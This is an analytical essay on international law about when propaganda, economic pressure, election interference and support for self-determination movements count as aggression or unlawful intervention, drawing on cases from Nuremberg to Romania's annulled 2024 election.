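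The Nuremberg prosecutors charged two men mainly for what they had said or published. One was Julius Streicher, who ran *Der Stürmer*, an antisemitic weekly. The judges acquitted him of the common plan to wage aggressive war, because no evidence showed that he had helped shape the policies that led to war. But they convicted him of crimes against humanity and sentenced him to death. He had called for the extermination of the Jews while Germans were murdering them in eastern Europe, and the judges found that he knew about the murders.

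Hans Fritzsche, a popular radio commentator, had passed the government's daily instructions to the German press and later ran the propaganda ministry's radio division. The judges accepted that a vigorous press campaign had preceded each major attack. But Fritzsche had not decided what the campaigns should say or attended the meetings at which Hitler planned the wars. Some of the news he broadcast was false, but the evidence did not prove that he knew this. His broadcasts were antisemitic, but the judges found that they did not urge the persecution or extermination of Jews. They acquitted him on every charge, though the Soviet judge dissented.

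Streicher's words were criminal because he called for murder and knew it was happening. Arousing enthusiasm for an aggressive war was not enough for a crime against peace. In 1949, American judges similarly convicted Otto Dietrich, the press chief whose instructions Fritzsche had passed on, of crimes against humanity but not of crimes against peace. The Rome Statute still makes public incitement a separate offence only for genocide.

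### Condemning war propaganda without banning it

In the autumn of 1947 Andrei Vyshinsky, the Soviet delegate at the UN, accused the American press of campaigning for a new war. He named eight people, including John Foster Dulles, a member of the American delegation. His draft resolution condemned war propaganda, particularly in the United States, Turkey and Greece, and called on all governments to prohibit it "on pain of criminal penalties".

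Governments objected most to the draft's paragraph on criminal penalties, which failed by 42 votes to 6, according to the committee's report to the UN General Assembly. The paragraph condemning war propaganda failed by only 23 votes to 18, with 14 abstentions, after Poland had the names of the three countries removed. Many governments that would have condemned war propaganda were evidently unwilling to prosecute people for it. Herbert Evatt of Australia said in the UN General Assembly's *Quatre-vingt-cinquième séance* (1947) that he also opposed propaganda that falsely accused others of planning aggression. He may well have had Vyshinsky's speech in mind.

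The committee then approved a milder text from Australia, Canada and France by 56 votes to none, and the UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote as Resolution 110 (II), *Measures to be taken against propaganda* (1947). The resolution condemns propaganda "designed or likely to provoke or encourage" a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It asks governments, within their constitutional limits, to promote friendly relations and spread information about people's desire for peace, but it does not ask them to ban anything. It treats propaganda as a possible cause of aggression rather than as aggression itself.

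### Fomenting civil strife

On 17 November 1950, during the Korean War, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 380 (V), which calls aggression the gravest of all crimes against peace, even if a state commits it "by fomenting civil strife in the interest of a foreign Power". The Assembly adopted it alongside *Duties of States in the event of the outbreak of hostilities*, which dealt mainly with ceasefires. The Soviet Union and its allies voted against Resolution 380 (V). The resolution does not define "fomenting", so it might cover an announcer who calls for mutiny or only a government that organises one.

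A companion resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Condemnation of propaganda against peace* (1950), counts incitement to aggression as propaganda against peace. It also counts measures that isolate people from the outside world by stopping the press and radio from reporting international events. A government that jammed foreign news to protect its people from hostile propaganda could therefore be accused of propaganda against peace itself. All three resolutions were non-binding recommendations.

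The International Law Commission's 1954 Draft Code of Offences would have made it a crime, separate from aggression, for state officials to undertake or encourage activities "calculated to foment civil strife" in another state, or to tolerate organised activities of that kind. The ban on toleration was especially broad, because it might have made a minister a criminal for letting exiles run a newspaper that called for revolution in their home country. In December 1954 the General Assembly postponed the code until it had a definition of aggression, and it never adopted the 1954 draft. The Commission left the offence out of its final draft in 1996.

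### "Ideological" aggression

The Soviet draft definition of 1950 listed only armed acts. When other delegates complained that it left out indirect aggression, the Soviet delegate offered to add the clause on armed bands from the 1933 London Conventions, according to the UN General Assembly's *308th Plenary Meeting* (1950). This did not satisfy governments worried about subversion without armed bands.

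The UN Secretary-General's *Question of defining aggression* (1952) collects delegates' arguments on this question. Bolivia wanted aggression to include inciting another state's people to rebel in order to change the political structure for a foreign power's benefit. China's delegate wanted to list the planting of "fifth columnists", agents who work for an enemy from inside a country. Gerald Fitzmaurice of Britain said that several million unarmed men sent into a small neighbouring state could take over its nerve centres and give that state grounds for self-defence. The Belgian delegate recalled that Hitler had sent army technicians into Austria disguised as tourists to seize its communications.

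The British and Belgian examples are strong arguments for covering infiltration but weaker ones for covering speech, since both depend on people who enter the country and take control of it. Other delegates did want to cover speech. Bert Röling of the Netherlands said that people now feared economic and ideological aggression even more than war. Lebanon's delegate criticised the Soviet draft for leaving out propaganda meant to overthrow economic, social or political systems. His wording could have covered B's broadcasts of the professor's lectures, if B hoped they would lead to a revolution.

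The Secretary-General was more cautious about speech. He distinguished foreign broadcasts that only spread a doctrine or discredit a government from those that incite civil strife, but admitted that the two were sometimes hard to tell apart. He also cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects the freedom to share information and ideas "regardless of frontiers". Jean Spiropoulos, now speaking for Greece, doubted that "fomenting civil strife" could apply to speeches or articles published in another state.

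Some delegates also worried about the consequences of calling such acts aggression. Egypt's representative argued that aggression in the UN Charter meant only armed attack. Fitzmaurice pointed out that if aggression could be ideological, the Security Council would gain power to act against it under Article 39. Röling went further and suggested that a right of self-defence based on self-preservation must apply to armed and ideological aggression alike. On that view, a state might be entitled to bomb a transmitter that another state used to broadcast hostile propaganda against it.

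In 1953 the Soviet Union proposed its own clause on ideological aggression. It covered war propaganda, propaganda for using weapons of mass destruction, and the promotion of fascist or racist views, but not the promotion of communism. Western governments wanted to cover fomenting civil strife, which they often accused communist movements of doing. Each side could describe the other's propaganda as aggression and its own as free speech or solidarity.

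None of the three rival drafts of 1969 included ideological aggression, and the negotiators avoided the dispute over it by limiting the final text to armed force. The Security Council can still call a campaign of incitement a threat to the peace, because the Charter does not limit that term to military acts.

### A treaty ban and a wider declaration

Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the General Assembly adopted in 1966, requires the parties to prohibit war propaganda by law. They must also prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Western governments opposed the article during drafting, partly because nobody had defined propaganda. A committee approved it in 1961 by 52 votes to 19, with 12 abstentions.

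In 1983 the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, limited the ban to propaganda that threatens or results in aggression or another breach of the peace contrary to the Charter. Advocating self-defence or self-determination remains lawful. B would therefore have to prohibit the general's appeal to seize the province. The announcer's call for a mutiny is harder to classify as "propaganda for war", because a revolt inside A is not necessarily a war between states.

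Several democracies refused to accept the rule in full. The Nordic countries made reservations to the ban on war propaganda, and Britain reserved the right not to pass further legislation. When the United States joined in 1992, it declared that Article 20 did not require it to restrict speech protected by its constitution.

In 1981 the General Assembly adopted a much broader declaration on non-interference by 120 votes to 22, with 6 abstentions. It includes a duty not to use hostile propaganda to interfere in another state's internal affairs, and a duty not to exploit or distort human rights issues for the same purpose. It also gives states a "right and duty" to combat false or distorted news that could be seen as such interference. The United States, Britain and most of Western Europe voted against it. The declaration is not binding, and the size of the opposition makes it poor evidence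 of customary law.

### Incitement or criticism?

A government that jails its critics at home could use a ban on foreign propaganda against critics abroad. Suppose state B's radio truthfully reports that state A's police torture prisoners, and crowds in A then attack police stations. Under the 1981 declaration, A could call the report a distorted use of human rights. The 1936 convention might not protect the broadcaster either, because its ban on incitement against internal order made no exception for true statements.

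This was a practical concern during the Cold War, when the Soviet government jammed Western stations for decades. It did not ratify the 1936 convention until 1983. Australia, Britain, France and the Netherlands withdrew between 1982 and 1985, while communist governments joined.

Supporters of a wider definition could answer that incitement may cause a war or destroy a government without any act on the 1974 list. If A's soldiers obey the announcer, for example, their government could fall without B sending any troops or armed bands.

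The Hungarian uprising of 1956 shows the danger of calling hostile propaganda aggression. Radio Free Europe, an American-funded station, broadcast to Hungary during the revolt, and a later internal review found that some programmes had given tactical advice or implied that Western help might come. The causes of the revolt were mostly Hungarian, but if international law had recognised ideological aggression, the Soviet government could have presented its invasion as a defence against the United States.

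Propaganda for war also leaves a smaller gap than it seems to. Once the general's listeners invade the province, the 1974 list covers the invasion. Before that, his broadcasts can be evidence of what B intends. Ricardo Alfaro, a Panamanian member of the International Law Commission, took this view in the United Nations report, classing propaganda with arms production and mobilisation as preparation that might lead to aggression or to self-defence.

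The remaining case is incitement to revolt without supplying weapons or money, since a state that arms rebels already breaks other rules. A narrow ban on calls for violence would cover the announcer but not the professor. A could respond by jamming the station, answering the broadcast or bringing a legal claim, none of which would kill anyone if A had misjudged the broadcast.

### The EU's ban on RT and Sputnik

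The European Union chose a non-military response of this kind after Russia invaded Ukraine. On 1 March 2022 its governments suspended broadcasts in the EU by Sputnik and several channels of RT, both Russian state outlets. They argued that the outlets were under the Kremlin's control, were "essential and instrumental" in supporting the aggression, and threatened public order and security in the EU. The ban was to last until the aggression ended and Russia stopped its propaganda against the EU. The outlets' staff could still carry out research and interviews.

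On 27 July 2022, the EU's General Court rejected RT France's challenge to the ban. The judges accepted that the ban restricted freedom of expression but found it proportionate. They pointed to programmes that presented the invasion as defensive. They also relied on Article 20 of the covenant, and held that propaganda for war includes continuous and concerted support for an unlawful war already in progress, particularly from an outlet that the aggressor state controls.

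This reading covers more than incitement to start a war, and it would be dangerous if it applied to any journalist who defended a government's case. The court's emphasis on state control and an ongoing war makes it narrower. The court did not hold that the broadcasts were themselves aggression. The European Federation of Journalists still objected to the ban as censorship, and a political body had imposed it rather than an independent media regulator.

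Russia had meanwhile made it a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, to spread what it considered false information about its armed forces. In June 2024 it retaliated against further EU bans by blocking 81 European media outlets, which it accused of spreading false information about the war.

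## When do economic pressure and election interference become unlawful?

Governments can also put pressure on one another by refusing to buy, sell or lend. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, Brazil proposed that the UN Charter's ban on force also cover "economic measures". Delegates rejected the amendment by 26 votes to 2. Most lawyers take the vote to mean that the ban does not cover economic pressure. The record gives few reasons for the vote, however, and some lawyers later argued that the delegates thought "force" already included economic pressure.

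Bolivia, whose economy depended mainly on tin exports, tried again in January 1952. It wanted the definition of aggression to include unilateral action that deprived a state of its income from fair trade or endangered its basic economy. Its delegate said that states were equal in law but not in wealth, so strong ones could press weak ones into unfair treaties. According to the United Nations report of 1952 on defining aggression, Fitzmaurice replied for Britain that no country had to sell its products to another unless an agreement bound it, and that under too broad a definition even tariffs and import quotas might become aggression. The Secretary-General also thought the idea could extend the concept of aggression almost without limit, because every state has the power to set its own tariffs.

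The Soviet draft of 1953 also had a clause on economic aggression, which covered economic pressure that threatened the basis of another state's economic life, measures to stop a state from nationalising its natural resources, and economic blockade. Iran had nationalised its British-owned oil industry two years earlier, and Britain had organised a boycott of Iranian oil. But the Soviet Union and its allies had also cut off trade with Yugoslavia after their 1948 quarrel with its leader, Tito.

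The International Law Commission's 1954 Draft Code of Offences, which never took effect, listed economic coercion as a crime separate from aggression. It covered officials who used "coercive measures of an economic or political character" to force another state's will and gain advantages from it. The Commission took this wording almost unchanged from the 1948 charter of the Organization of American States.

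These proposals failed mainly because nobody could say where hard bargaining ended and aggression began. Calling an embargo aggression might also have encouraged its target to claim a right to fight back, and every government could imagine wanting to use economic pressure itself. In October 1973, while the UN committee was working on its definition, Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States and the Netherlands. Some American lawyers then argued that economic coercion was illegal, and Arab lawyers defended it. The committee avoided the question by limiting the 1974 Definition to armed force.

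### Blockades and embargoes

The 1974 list does include a blockade of a state's ports or coasts by another state's armed forces. An embargo may do as much damage, but the state imposing it forbids only its own companies to trade with the target, which can look for other suppliers. In a blockade, warships also stop other countries' ships, and a captain who sails on risks being fired at.

In February 1962, President Kennedy banned almost all American trade with Cuba. In October, after discovering Soviet missiles there, he sent the navy to stop ships carrying weapons to the island. He called this a "quarantine", partly because a blockade was traditionally an act of war.

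On 16 December 2025, President Trump announced a "total and complete blockade" of sanctioned oil tankers travelling to or from Venezuela. American forces had already seized one tanker, the *Skipper*, and soon took others. A group of UN human rights experts, including the international lawyer Ben Saul, called the measure a use of force and armed aggression under the 1974 Definition. The American government said it was enforcing sanctions. It had a court warrant for the *Skipper*, which was falsely flying Guyana's flag, and the law of the sea lets a warship board a vessel without nationality. Tankers working for the American company Chevron also kept sailing, so the ports were not completely closed. The sanctions argument is weaker for ships with a valid flag, because one country's sanctions do not give it authority over another country's ships on the high seas. The experts' view is more convincing,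 because a navy that decides by force which tankers may use Venezuela's ports controls the country's main export, even if it lets some tankers through.

Cuba's position in 2026 is harder to classify. On 29 January, Trump signed an order that allowed tariffs on goods from any country supplying Cuba with oil. Ryan (2026) claims in *U.N. votes to end blockade against Cuba over U.S. opposition*, an article for a campaign group sympathetic to Cuba, that the United States then intercepted and seized fuel shipments bound for the island. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, denied that there was a blockade, saying that no ring of warships surrounded Cuba and that its ports were open (*Cuba wins UN vote against US embargo with weakest backing*, The Straits Times, 2026). He also said that American companies had exported $876 million in goods to Cuba in eight months (*UN General Assembly calls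 on US to lift embargo against Cuba*, UA.News, 2026).

The threatened tariffs are economic pressure, however badly they hurt Cuba, so they are not aggression under the 1974 Definition. The seizures would be more than economic pressure if they took place as Ryan describes. Waltz's test is too narrow, since a navy can close a port from far out at sea without forming a ring of ships. But a few seizures would not be a blockade of the coast if most other ships could still come and go.

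### The duty of non-intervention

A state that uses economic pressure without armed force may still break the duty of non-intervention. The General Assembly set out this duty in Resolution 2131, adopted in December 1965 by 109 votes to none, with only Britain abstaining. The preamble equates armed intervention, but not economic pressure, with aggression. A separate paragraph forbids states from using economic, political or other measures to coerce another state into subordinating its sovereign rights "or to secure from it advantages of any kind". The United States voted in favour but regarded the text as a political declaration rather than a statement of law.

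Resolution 2625, the 1970 declaration on friendly relations, carries more weight than the 1965 text because governments negotiated it as a statement of law and adopted it by consensus. It repeats the sentence on economic measures but replaces "or" with "and". Under the 1965 wording, a threat to raise tariffs might have been unlawful merely because the state making it wanted a better price for its wheat. The change means that the state must also be trying to make the other state give up a sovereign choice. Developing countries wanted the declaration to treat economic pressure as force, but Western governments refused.

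In 1986, the ICJ ruled on Nicaragua's complaint about American support for the contras and turned the duty not to intervene into a two-part test. The pressure must concern matters that a state may decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy, and it must be coercive. The judges called coercion the "very essence" of prohibited intervention but did not define it.

Coercion counts as intervention only if it concerns a choice the target state is free to make. No state is free to invade its neighbour, so sanctions meant to make Russia leave Ukraine are not intervention, even if they are coercive. They may still break other rules, such as trade agreements or human rights law. Some disputes involve both choices a state is free to make and conduct the law forbids. When Saudi Arabia and its allies cut off trade and transport links with Qatar in 2017, they made thirteen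 demands. One was to close the Al Jazeera television network, which was Qatar's decision to make. Its neighbours also accused it of financing terrorists, which no state is free to do, so a demand to stop would have been legitimate if the accusation was true. The weakness of this approach is that the state applying the pressure is the first to judge whether the target has broken the law.

### The embargo on Nicaragua

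Nicaragua also complained about American economic measures. The United States had stopped aid to Nicaragua, cut imports of Nicaraguan sugar by 90 percent in 1983, and banned trade with the country in May 1985. The ICJ said only that it was "unable to regard" these measures as a breach of the customary rule on non-intervention.

The court did hold that the embargo broke a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. It said that a state need not continue trading longer than it sees fit unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it to. This explains why an embargo is not unlawful in itself, but not why it remains lawful when its purpose is to change another country's political system, which the judges had just described as a matter of free choice. They probably avoided the question because governments disagreed deeply about it.

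### The votes on Cuba

The General Assembly has voted 34 times since 1992 to call for an end to the American embargo on Cuba. The vote on 28 October 2026 was 130 to 17, with 25 abstentions, compared with 165 to 7, with 12 abstentions, in 2025. UA.News reports that support is now at its lowest since 1995. Germany and Italy were among the countries that switched to abstaining, according to Báo Gia Lai's *130 quốc gia ủng hộ nghị quyết của Liên hợp quốc*, a Vietnamese newspaper report. Chile and Peru said they abstained because of the human rights situation in Cuba.

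Cuba's foreign minister said the United States had threatened governments with tariffs, visa refusals and support for their domestic opponents if they did not change their votes at the UN. If that is true, the threats may themselves have been unlawful intervention, since each state has the right to decide freely how to vote there.

The UN vote against the US embargo on Cuba is poor evidence of whether the embargo is legal. The resolution is only a recommendation. It reaffirms the principle of non-intervention, but it also objects to the effect of American laws on other countries' companies, as Global Times' *UN votes overwhelmingly against US embargo on Cuba* (2026) notes. A government can therefore support the resolution without thinking the embargo itself is illegal. The European Union, for example, opposes the effects on foreign companies but imposes many sanctions of its own. Support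 for the resolution has fallen, but this does not show that governments now think the embargo is lawful, because American pressure and Cuba's human rights record could also explain the change.

### Two accounts of coercion

The ICJ left coercion undefined, so lawyers have had to define it themselves. On one account, a state coerces another by making a demand and threatening harm if the other refuses. The target can still refuse, but the coercing state may then carry out the threat.

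It is hard to say how serious the harm must be. Under the narrowest answer, only force and support for rebels count. A wider answer adds any harm that breaks another legal rule, such as jailing a country's citizens on false charges to extract a concession. The widest also includes severe harm that would otherwise be lawful. Many countries' blackmail laws work in the same way. A man may tell his neighbour's employer an embarrassing truth, and he may ask his neighbour for money, but he commits a crime if he threatens to tell the employer unless the neighbour pays. By the same reasoning, a state that is free to stop trading with its neighbour might still act unlawfully if it threatens to stop unless the neighbour changes its constitution.

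Western governments long resisted this idea, but the European Union moved towards it in 2023, after China restricted trade with Lithuania over its relations with Taiwan. An EU law now allows countermeasures against countries that use trade or investment measures to interfere in the sovereign choices of the EU or its members.

On the other account, a state coerces another by depriving it of control over its own affairs, whether or not it makes a demand. This account covers some conduct that the threat account cannot explain. For example, the ICJ held that the United States had intervened in Nicaragua by funding the contras, without needing to find that the United States had issued an ultimatum. A government may not know at the time that it has lost control in this way.

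The control account could cover too much, however. A state might release malware into its neighbour's army computers and accidentally disable the election commission as well. New Zealand's government would not call that intervention, because it holds that intervention requires an intention to take away control. It accepts that one can sometimes infer this intention from the effects. Without that requirement, even pollution drifting over a border might count as intervention if it forced the neighbour to change its policies.

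Neither account needs to require that the pressure succeeds. Caroline Krass, then general counsel of the US Defense Department, argued in 2023 that such a requirement would penalise states with good defences. An otherwise unlawful cyberattack would become lawful if the target stopped it.

### Four ways to influence an election

Choosing a government is one of the clearest examples of what a state may decide freely, so the legality of election interference depends on whether it is coercive. In the table, state B wants the Blue Party to win an election in state A.

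| What B does | Does B force a choice by threat? | Does B deprive A of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the computers and alters the vote count | No, because it makes no demand | Yes, because A's voters no longer decide the result |
| Steals emails from a rival party and leaks them | No, unless it first uses them for blackmail | Doubtful, because voters still decide, though B has chosen what they learn |
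| Buys advertisements through accounts that pretend to belong to A's citizens | No | Doubtful, and probably not if the campaign is small |
| Openly endorses the Blue Party | No | No |

The threat account does not cover the most serious act on the list, altering the vote count. This is the best argument for the control account, because governments that have published their views on the point generally agree that manipulating election results is unlawful intervention. Stealing the emails may also violate A's sovereignty and criminal law, whether or not publishing them is coercive.

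An open endorsement can become coercive if B attaches a threat to it. In October 2025, shortly before Argentina's congressional elections, Trump said that the United States would not be generous with Argentina if President Javier Milei lost. The United States was arranging a $20 billion credit line for Argentina at the time. It did not owe Argentina this help, so the remark could be intervention only if a threat of lawful but severe harm can count as coercion.

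### The United States in 2016 and Romania in 2024

Russia used the middle two methods in the 2016 American election. Its military intelligence service stole emails from the Democratic Party and from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, then released them through invented personas and WikiLeaks. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, ran social media accounts in the names of made-up Americans. It spent only about $100,000 on Facebook advertisements, but Facebook estimated that the company's posts may have reached 126 million people. Russian hackers also broke into the voter registration system in Illinois, though American investigators found no evidence that they changed any votes.

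Two days after the 2016 US election, Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, said that a cyber operation would clearly violate the rule on non-intervention if it interfered with a country's ability to hold an election or manipulated the results. Russia's leaks and fake accounts had not obviously done either. When President Obama expelled 35 Russian officials that December, he accused Russia of undermining "established international norms of behavior" but did not call its operation an unlawful intervention. He may have wanted to keep American options open, but his wording also suggests that his lawyers were unsure whether the operation was coercive.

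Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had been far behind in most polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23 percent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. The government then published intelligence reports that described a coordinated TikTok campaign for him and more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election. It held that covert promotion and undeclared funding had distorted the vote and made the contest unequal.

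The court applied Romania's constitution and could annul the election because voters had been misled, without having to decide whether another state was responsible or had used coercion. To establish that Russia had intervened unlawfully, Romania would also need to prove that Russia was responsible and that the deception was coercive. The intelligence reports pointed towards Russia, which denied involvement, but the published evidence was thin. The Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, one of Georgescu's opponents, had paid for a TikTok campaign that benefited him.

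Annulling the election took the decision away from voters more than the TikTok videos had. Romanians chose a president in a new election in May 2025, but Georgescu was not allowed to stand.

### What governments say about coercion

The Dutch government's definition of coercion is close to the threat account. In 2019 the government described coercion as compelling a state to do something it would not do voluntarily, and said that the aim must be to change the state's behaviour. It gave attempts to influence elections through social media as an example of interference, but did not say when they become coercive. It acknowledged that the definition was not yet settled.

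Britain has moved closer to the control account. Suella Braverman, then attorney general, said in 2022 that an operation could be coercive even if nobody could name a specific act the victim had been forced into. Britain has a particular reason to want a broad definition of coercion, because it does not recognise a separate rule under which a cyber operation can violate a state's sovereignty without being coercive. Most governments that have published a view do recognise one.

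The German government compares cyber operations with older forms of coercion by their scale and effects. It requires intention and says the foreign state's conduct must bend the victim's will. In 2021, it gave two examples involving elections: disabling the technology used to hold the vote, and spreading disinformation to incite riots that seriously disrupt the voting. It compared the second to supporting rebels.

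All three positions could cover altered vote counts, though the Dutch wording fits them least well. None clearly covers the Internet Research Agency's advertisements. Germany's position comes closest to covering disinformation, but its example depends on violence that stops people from voting, so a false story that only changes their minds would not be enough.

### Deception without threats

It is hard to say whether deception counts as coercion, because it works through the victims' own decisions. CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, an entry in an online guide to cyber law, concludes that propaganda and persuasion are not coercive under either approach it discusses. Wheatley (2020) disagrees about disinformation, arguing in *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-intervention Principle* that a state coerces another if it uses false information to manipulate the views of the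 other state's population or to paralyse that state's policy.

There is a good case for Wheatley's view. A voter who rejects a candidate because of an invented crime has lost a choice, much as someone who signs a forged contract has not really agreed to it. But election campaigns are full of false claims, and nobody can reliably measure how many votes a particular lie has changed. A broad ban would also help governments that want to call foreign criticism disinformation, as the Cold War disputes over radio broadcasts showed.

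The gap also persists because powerful states use these methods. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 81 American and 36 Soviet or Russian attempts to influence foreign elections between 1946 and 2000, some open and some secret. A narrower rule could forbid governments from posing as another country's citizens during an election campaign. That would cover the Internet Research Agency's fake American accounts without restricting foreign broadcasters, but it would also restrict governments that might otherwise support it. In 2024 Reuters reported that the US military had run fake accounts posing as Filipinos during the pandemic to discredit a Chinese vaccine.

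## Are struggles for self-determination exempt?

Western governments kept economic pressure out of the 1974 Definition. Newly independent states also wanted to exclude help for movements fighting colonial rule, and they obtained a clause on self-determination, the right of a people to decide its own political status.

Under Article 7, nothing in the Definition can prejudice the right to self-determination of peoples "forcibly deprived" of it, particularly those under "colonial and racist régimes or other forms of alien domination". The Definition also cannot prejudice their right to "struggle" for self-determination and to "seek and receive support", as long as the struggle and support accord with the UN Charter and the 1970 declaration on friendly relations.

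The Definition applies only to states, so a liberation movement that is not a state cannot commit aggression under it. The dispute is about states that help such movements. Article 7 mentions Article 3 in particular because Article 3(g) covers sending armed bands.

### The wars behind the clause

While the committee was drafting, Portugal was fighting independence movements in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau. White minorities ruled Rhodesia and South Africa, and South Africa also occupied Namibia. The Organisation of African Unity collected money and weapons for the movements, and neighbouring countries gave them bases. Frelimo, the main movement in Mozambique, trained its fighters in Tanzania. If this help made Tanzania an aggressor, Portugal could claim that an attack on Tanzania was self-defence. Arab states had a similar interest in protecting support for the Palestinians.

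Some delegates argued in 1971 that a committee defining unlawful force also had to consider when force was lawful, and that colonial peoples could use force against rulers who forcibly denied them self-determination. According to the United Nations report on that debate, others answered that existing texts already dealt with self-determination and that including it would distort the definition. Australia's delegate explained the Western worry in 1974, saying he did not want a text that excused states for fomenting armed civil strife or organising armed bands in other countries.

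The committee adopted the compromise on 12 April 1974. Thirteen days later, Portuguese officers tired of the colonial wars overthrew their government, and by the end of 1975 all of Portugal's African colonies were independent.

### What the words leave open

The word "struggle" in the Definition can mean anything from a strike to a war. Syria's delegate regretted that an earlier version's mention of a right to use force had been dropped. The General Assembly was willing to be explicit when it could decide by majority. On 29 November 1974, two weeks before adopting the Definition, it affirmed that peoples could seek liberation by all available means, "including armed struggle". Forcese (2024), in *Use of Force and Self-Determination*, gives the vote as 107 to 1, with 20 abstentions. He doubts that such resolutions settle the law, because they describe the struggle as legitimate rather than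 legal and a group of Western states regularly opposed them.

"Support" in Article 7 could mean a vote at the UN, a shipment of rifles or an army. The French delegate noted that the article did not guarantee that those who supported a people's struggle for freedom would not be accused of aggression, though he thought such a guarantee would have been logical. The ICJ did not settle the point in 1986. It held that arming the contras was an unlawful use of force, but added that decolonisation was not at issue in the case.

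The phrase "forcibly deprived" does not specify when the force must have occurred. If an old conquest counts, almost every colonial people qualifies, and so do many minorities in independent states. If only present repression counts, a people whose rulers quietly ignore its demands does not qualify. Yugoslavia's delegate wanted to delete "forcibly" because rulers can also take away a people's rights by subtler means.

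The reference to the Charter does not help much either, because the two sides disagreed about what the Charter allowed. Western delegates were thinking of the Charter's ban on force. Madagascar's delegate thought the struggle of oppressed peoples fully complied with Article 51, on self-defence.

The word "particularly" also leaves the list of peoples open, so a group outside a colony or a racist state can claim to be under "other forms of alien domination".

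### Two readings on the day of adoption

The committee adopted the text by consensus, and delegates immediately gave their own interpretations of it. The United Nations report on the session records these positions:

| Delegation | What the people may do | What other states may do |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Take up arms against colonial rulers | Give political and material aid |
| Algeria | Use armed force, on the same footing as self-defence | Help, which is a duty as well as a right |
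| Egypt | Fight by all means, including force | Assist the struggle |
| Britain | Resist those who forcibly deprive them of their right | Support legitimate resistance |
| Canada | Struggle by peaceful means | Support the struggle, but not violence outside self-defence or the Charter |
| United States | Act in accordance with the Charter; Article 7 does not mention force | Not use armed force that would otherwise be aggression |

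The American delegate added that even if Article 7 had mentioned force, it would not have made a state's use of force lawful. At most, it might have advised the Security Council to consider the purposes of the states involved.

Canada's reading is hard to apply to a people already under attack. The 1970 declaration forbids states to suppress self-determination by force, and refers to the people's "resistance" to such action. Even Britain accepted that a people could resist in that case. The narrow reading is stronger, however, on whether other states may send troops. The Soviet and Algerian delegates spoke of aid and assistance, and neither expressly claimed that an outside state could invade. Forcese concludes that a liberation movement has no right under international law to fight but does not commit aggression by fighting, and that an outside state may not use force on its behalf.

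Supplying weapons is the hardest case, but countries such as Tanzania may have needed Article 7 less than they thought, because the negotiators had already kept "organising or supporting" out of Article 3(g).

### Goa

Portugal had ruled Goa, on India's west coast, since 1510, and refused to give it up after India became independent. On 18 December 1961 Indian troops invaded Goa and two smaller Portuguese territories, Daman and Diu. The Portuguese surrendered the next day, and India annexed all three.

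In the Security Council, Portugal said that Goa was part of Portugal, not a colony. India's delegate, C.S. Jha, called it part of India under unlawful occupation. Sharma, writing in the *India Tribune*, quotes him as saying that removing colonialism from India was an "article of faith" for its people, "Charter or no Charter". Jha also hinted at self-defence, arguing that the people of Goa were Indians. The United States agreed that Goa was a colony, but said that the General Assembly's 1960 declaration on decolonisation could not override the Charter's ban on force.

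France, Turkey, Britain and the United States proposed the United Nations' *Joint draft resolution* (1961), which called on India to withdraw. It won seven votes to four, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. A rival draft asking Portugal to cooperate with India lost by the same margin. The Western sponsors did not take the matter to the General Assembly, where anti-colonial feeling was strong. On 19 December the Assembly instead condemned Portugal for refusing to report on its colonies.

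If the 1974 Definition had existed, India would have been the aggressor on the narrow reading, because it used force first, invaded and annexed territory. On the wide reading, the people of Goa were under colonial rule and India could help them. But the Indian army went far beyond helping a Goan movement and took the territory for India, and nobody asked the inhabitants whether they wanted to join India or become independent. A vote in 1967 let them choose only between remaining a separate territory within India and merging with a neighbouring state.

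India's main argument was really about who owned the land. If ownership were a defence, any government with an old claim could invade. The arbitrators in the Badme case later warned of this danger. Most governments nevertheless came to accept the result. Portugal signed a treaty recognising Indian sovereignty on 31 December 1974, seventeen days after the General Assembly adopted the Definition.

### East Pakistan

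In 1971 Pakistan had two parts, separated by about 1,600 kilometres of India. More than half of its people lived in the east, most of them Bengalis. In the election of December 1970 the Awami League, which wanted wide autonomy for the east, won 160 of the 162 seats contested there and a majority in the national parliament. The military government postponed the parliament's first session, and in March 1971 the army began killing Bengali civilians and politicians. The Awami League's leaders declared the east independent as Bangladesh, and about ten million people fled to India.

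India armed and trained Bengali guerrillas, and in November its own troops began crossing the border. On 3 December Pakistan bombed Indian airfields, and India launched a full invasion of the east. The Pakistani forces there surrendered on 16 December.

The Soviet Union vetoed two Security Council drafts calling for a ceasefire and withdrawal, each of which had won eleven votes. The Council then passed the matter to the General Assembly, which called for the same measures on 7 December by 104 votes to 11, with 10 abstentions, but did not name an aggressor. India ignored the call until it had won the war. On 21 December, after the fighting had ended, the Council demanded that the ceasefire hold and that troops withdraw as soon as practicable.

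The Bengalis had a stronger claim to be a people denied self-determination than to be a colony. The 1970 declaration protects the territorial integrity of states whose government represents the whole people "without distinction as to race, creed or colour", and Pakistan's rulers had refused to let the winners of an election take power. On the wide reading, Article 7 would therefore have covered the guns and training India gave the guerrillas. On the narrow reading, this help was an unlawful use of force, whatever the Pakistani army was doing. An invasion goes beyond what even the Soviet and Algerian delegates described in 1974.

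India invoked self-determination and spoke of rescuing the Bengalis, but it mainly argued that Pakistan had attacked first. Pakistan's bombing on 3 December supports that argument, though the argument is weaker because Indian troops had already crossed the border in November. The UN admitted Bangladesh in September 1974, after Pakistan had recognised it. By then governments were deciding whether a functioning state could join, so its admission is poor evidence that they thought the invasion lawful.

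### Does Article 7 apply at the ICC?

The Kampala amendments copied the list of acts from Article 3 of the Definition into Article 8 bis of the International Criminal Court's *Rome Statute*. The list ends with the sending of armed bands, and no clause on self-determination follows. But Article 8 bis provides that the listed acts count as aggression "in accordance with" Resolution 3314.

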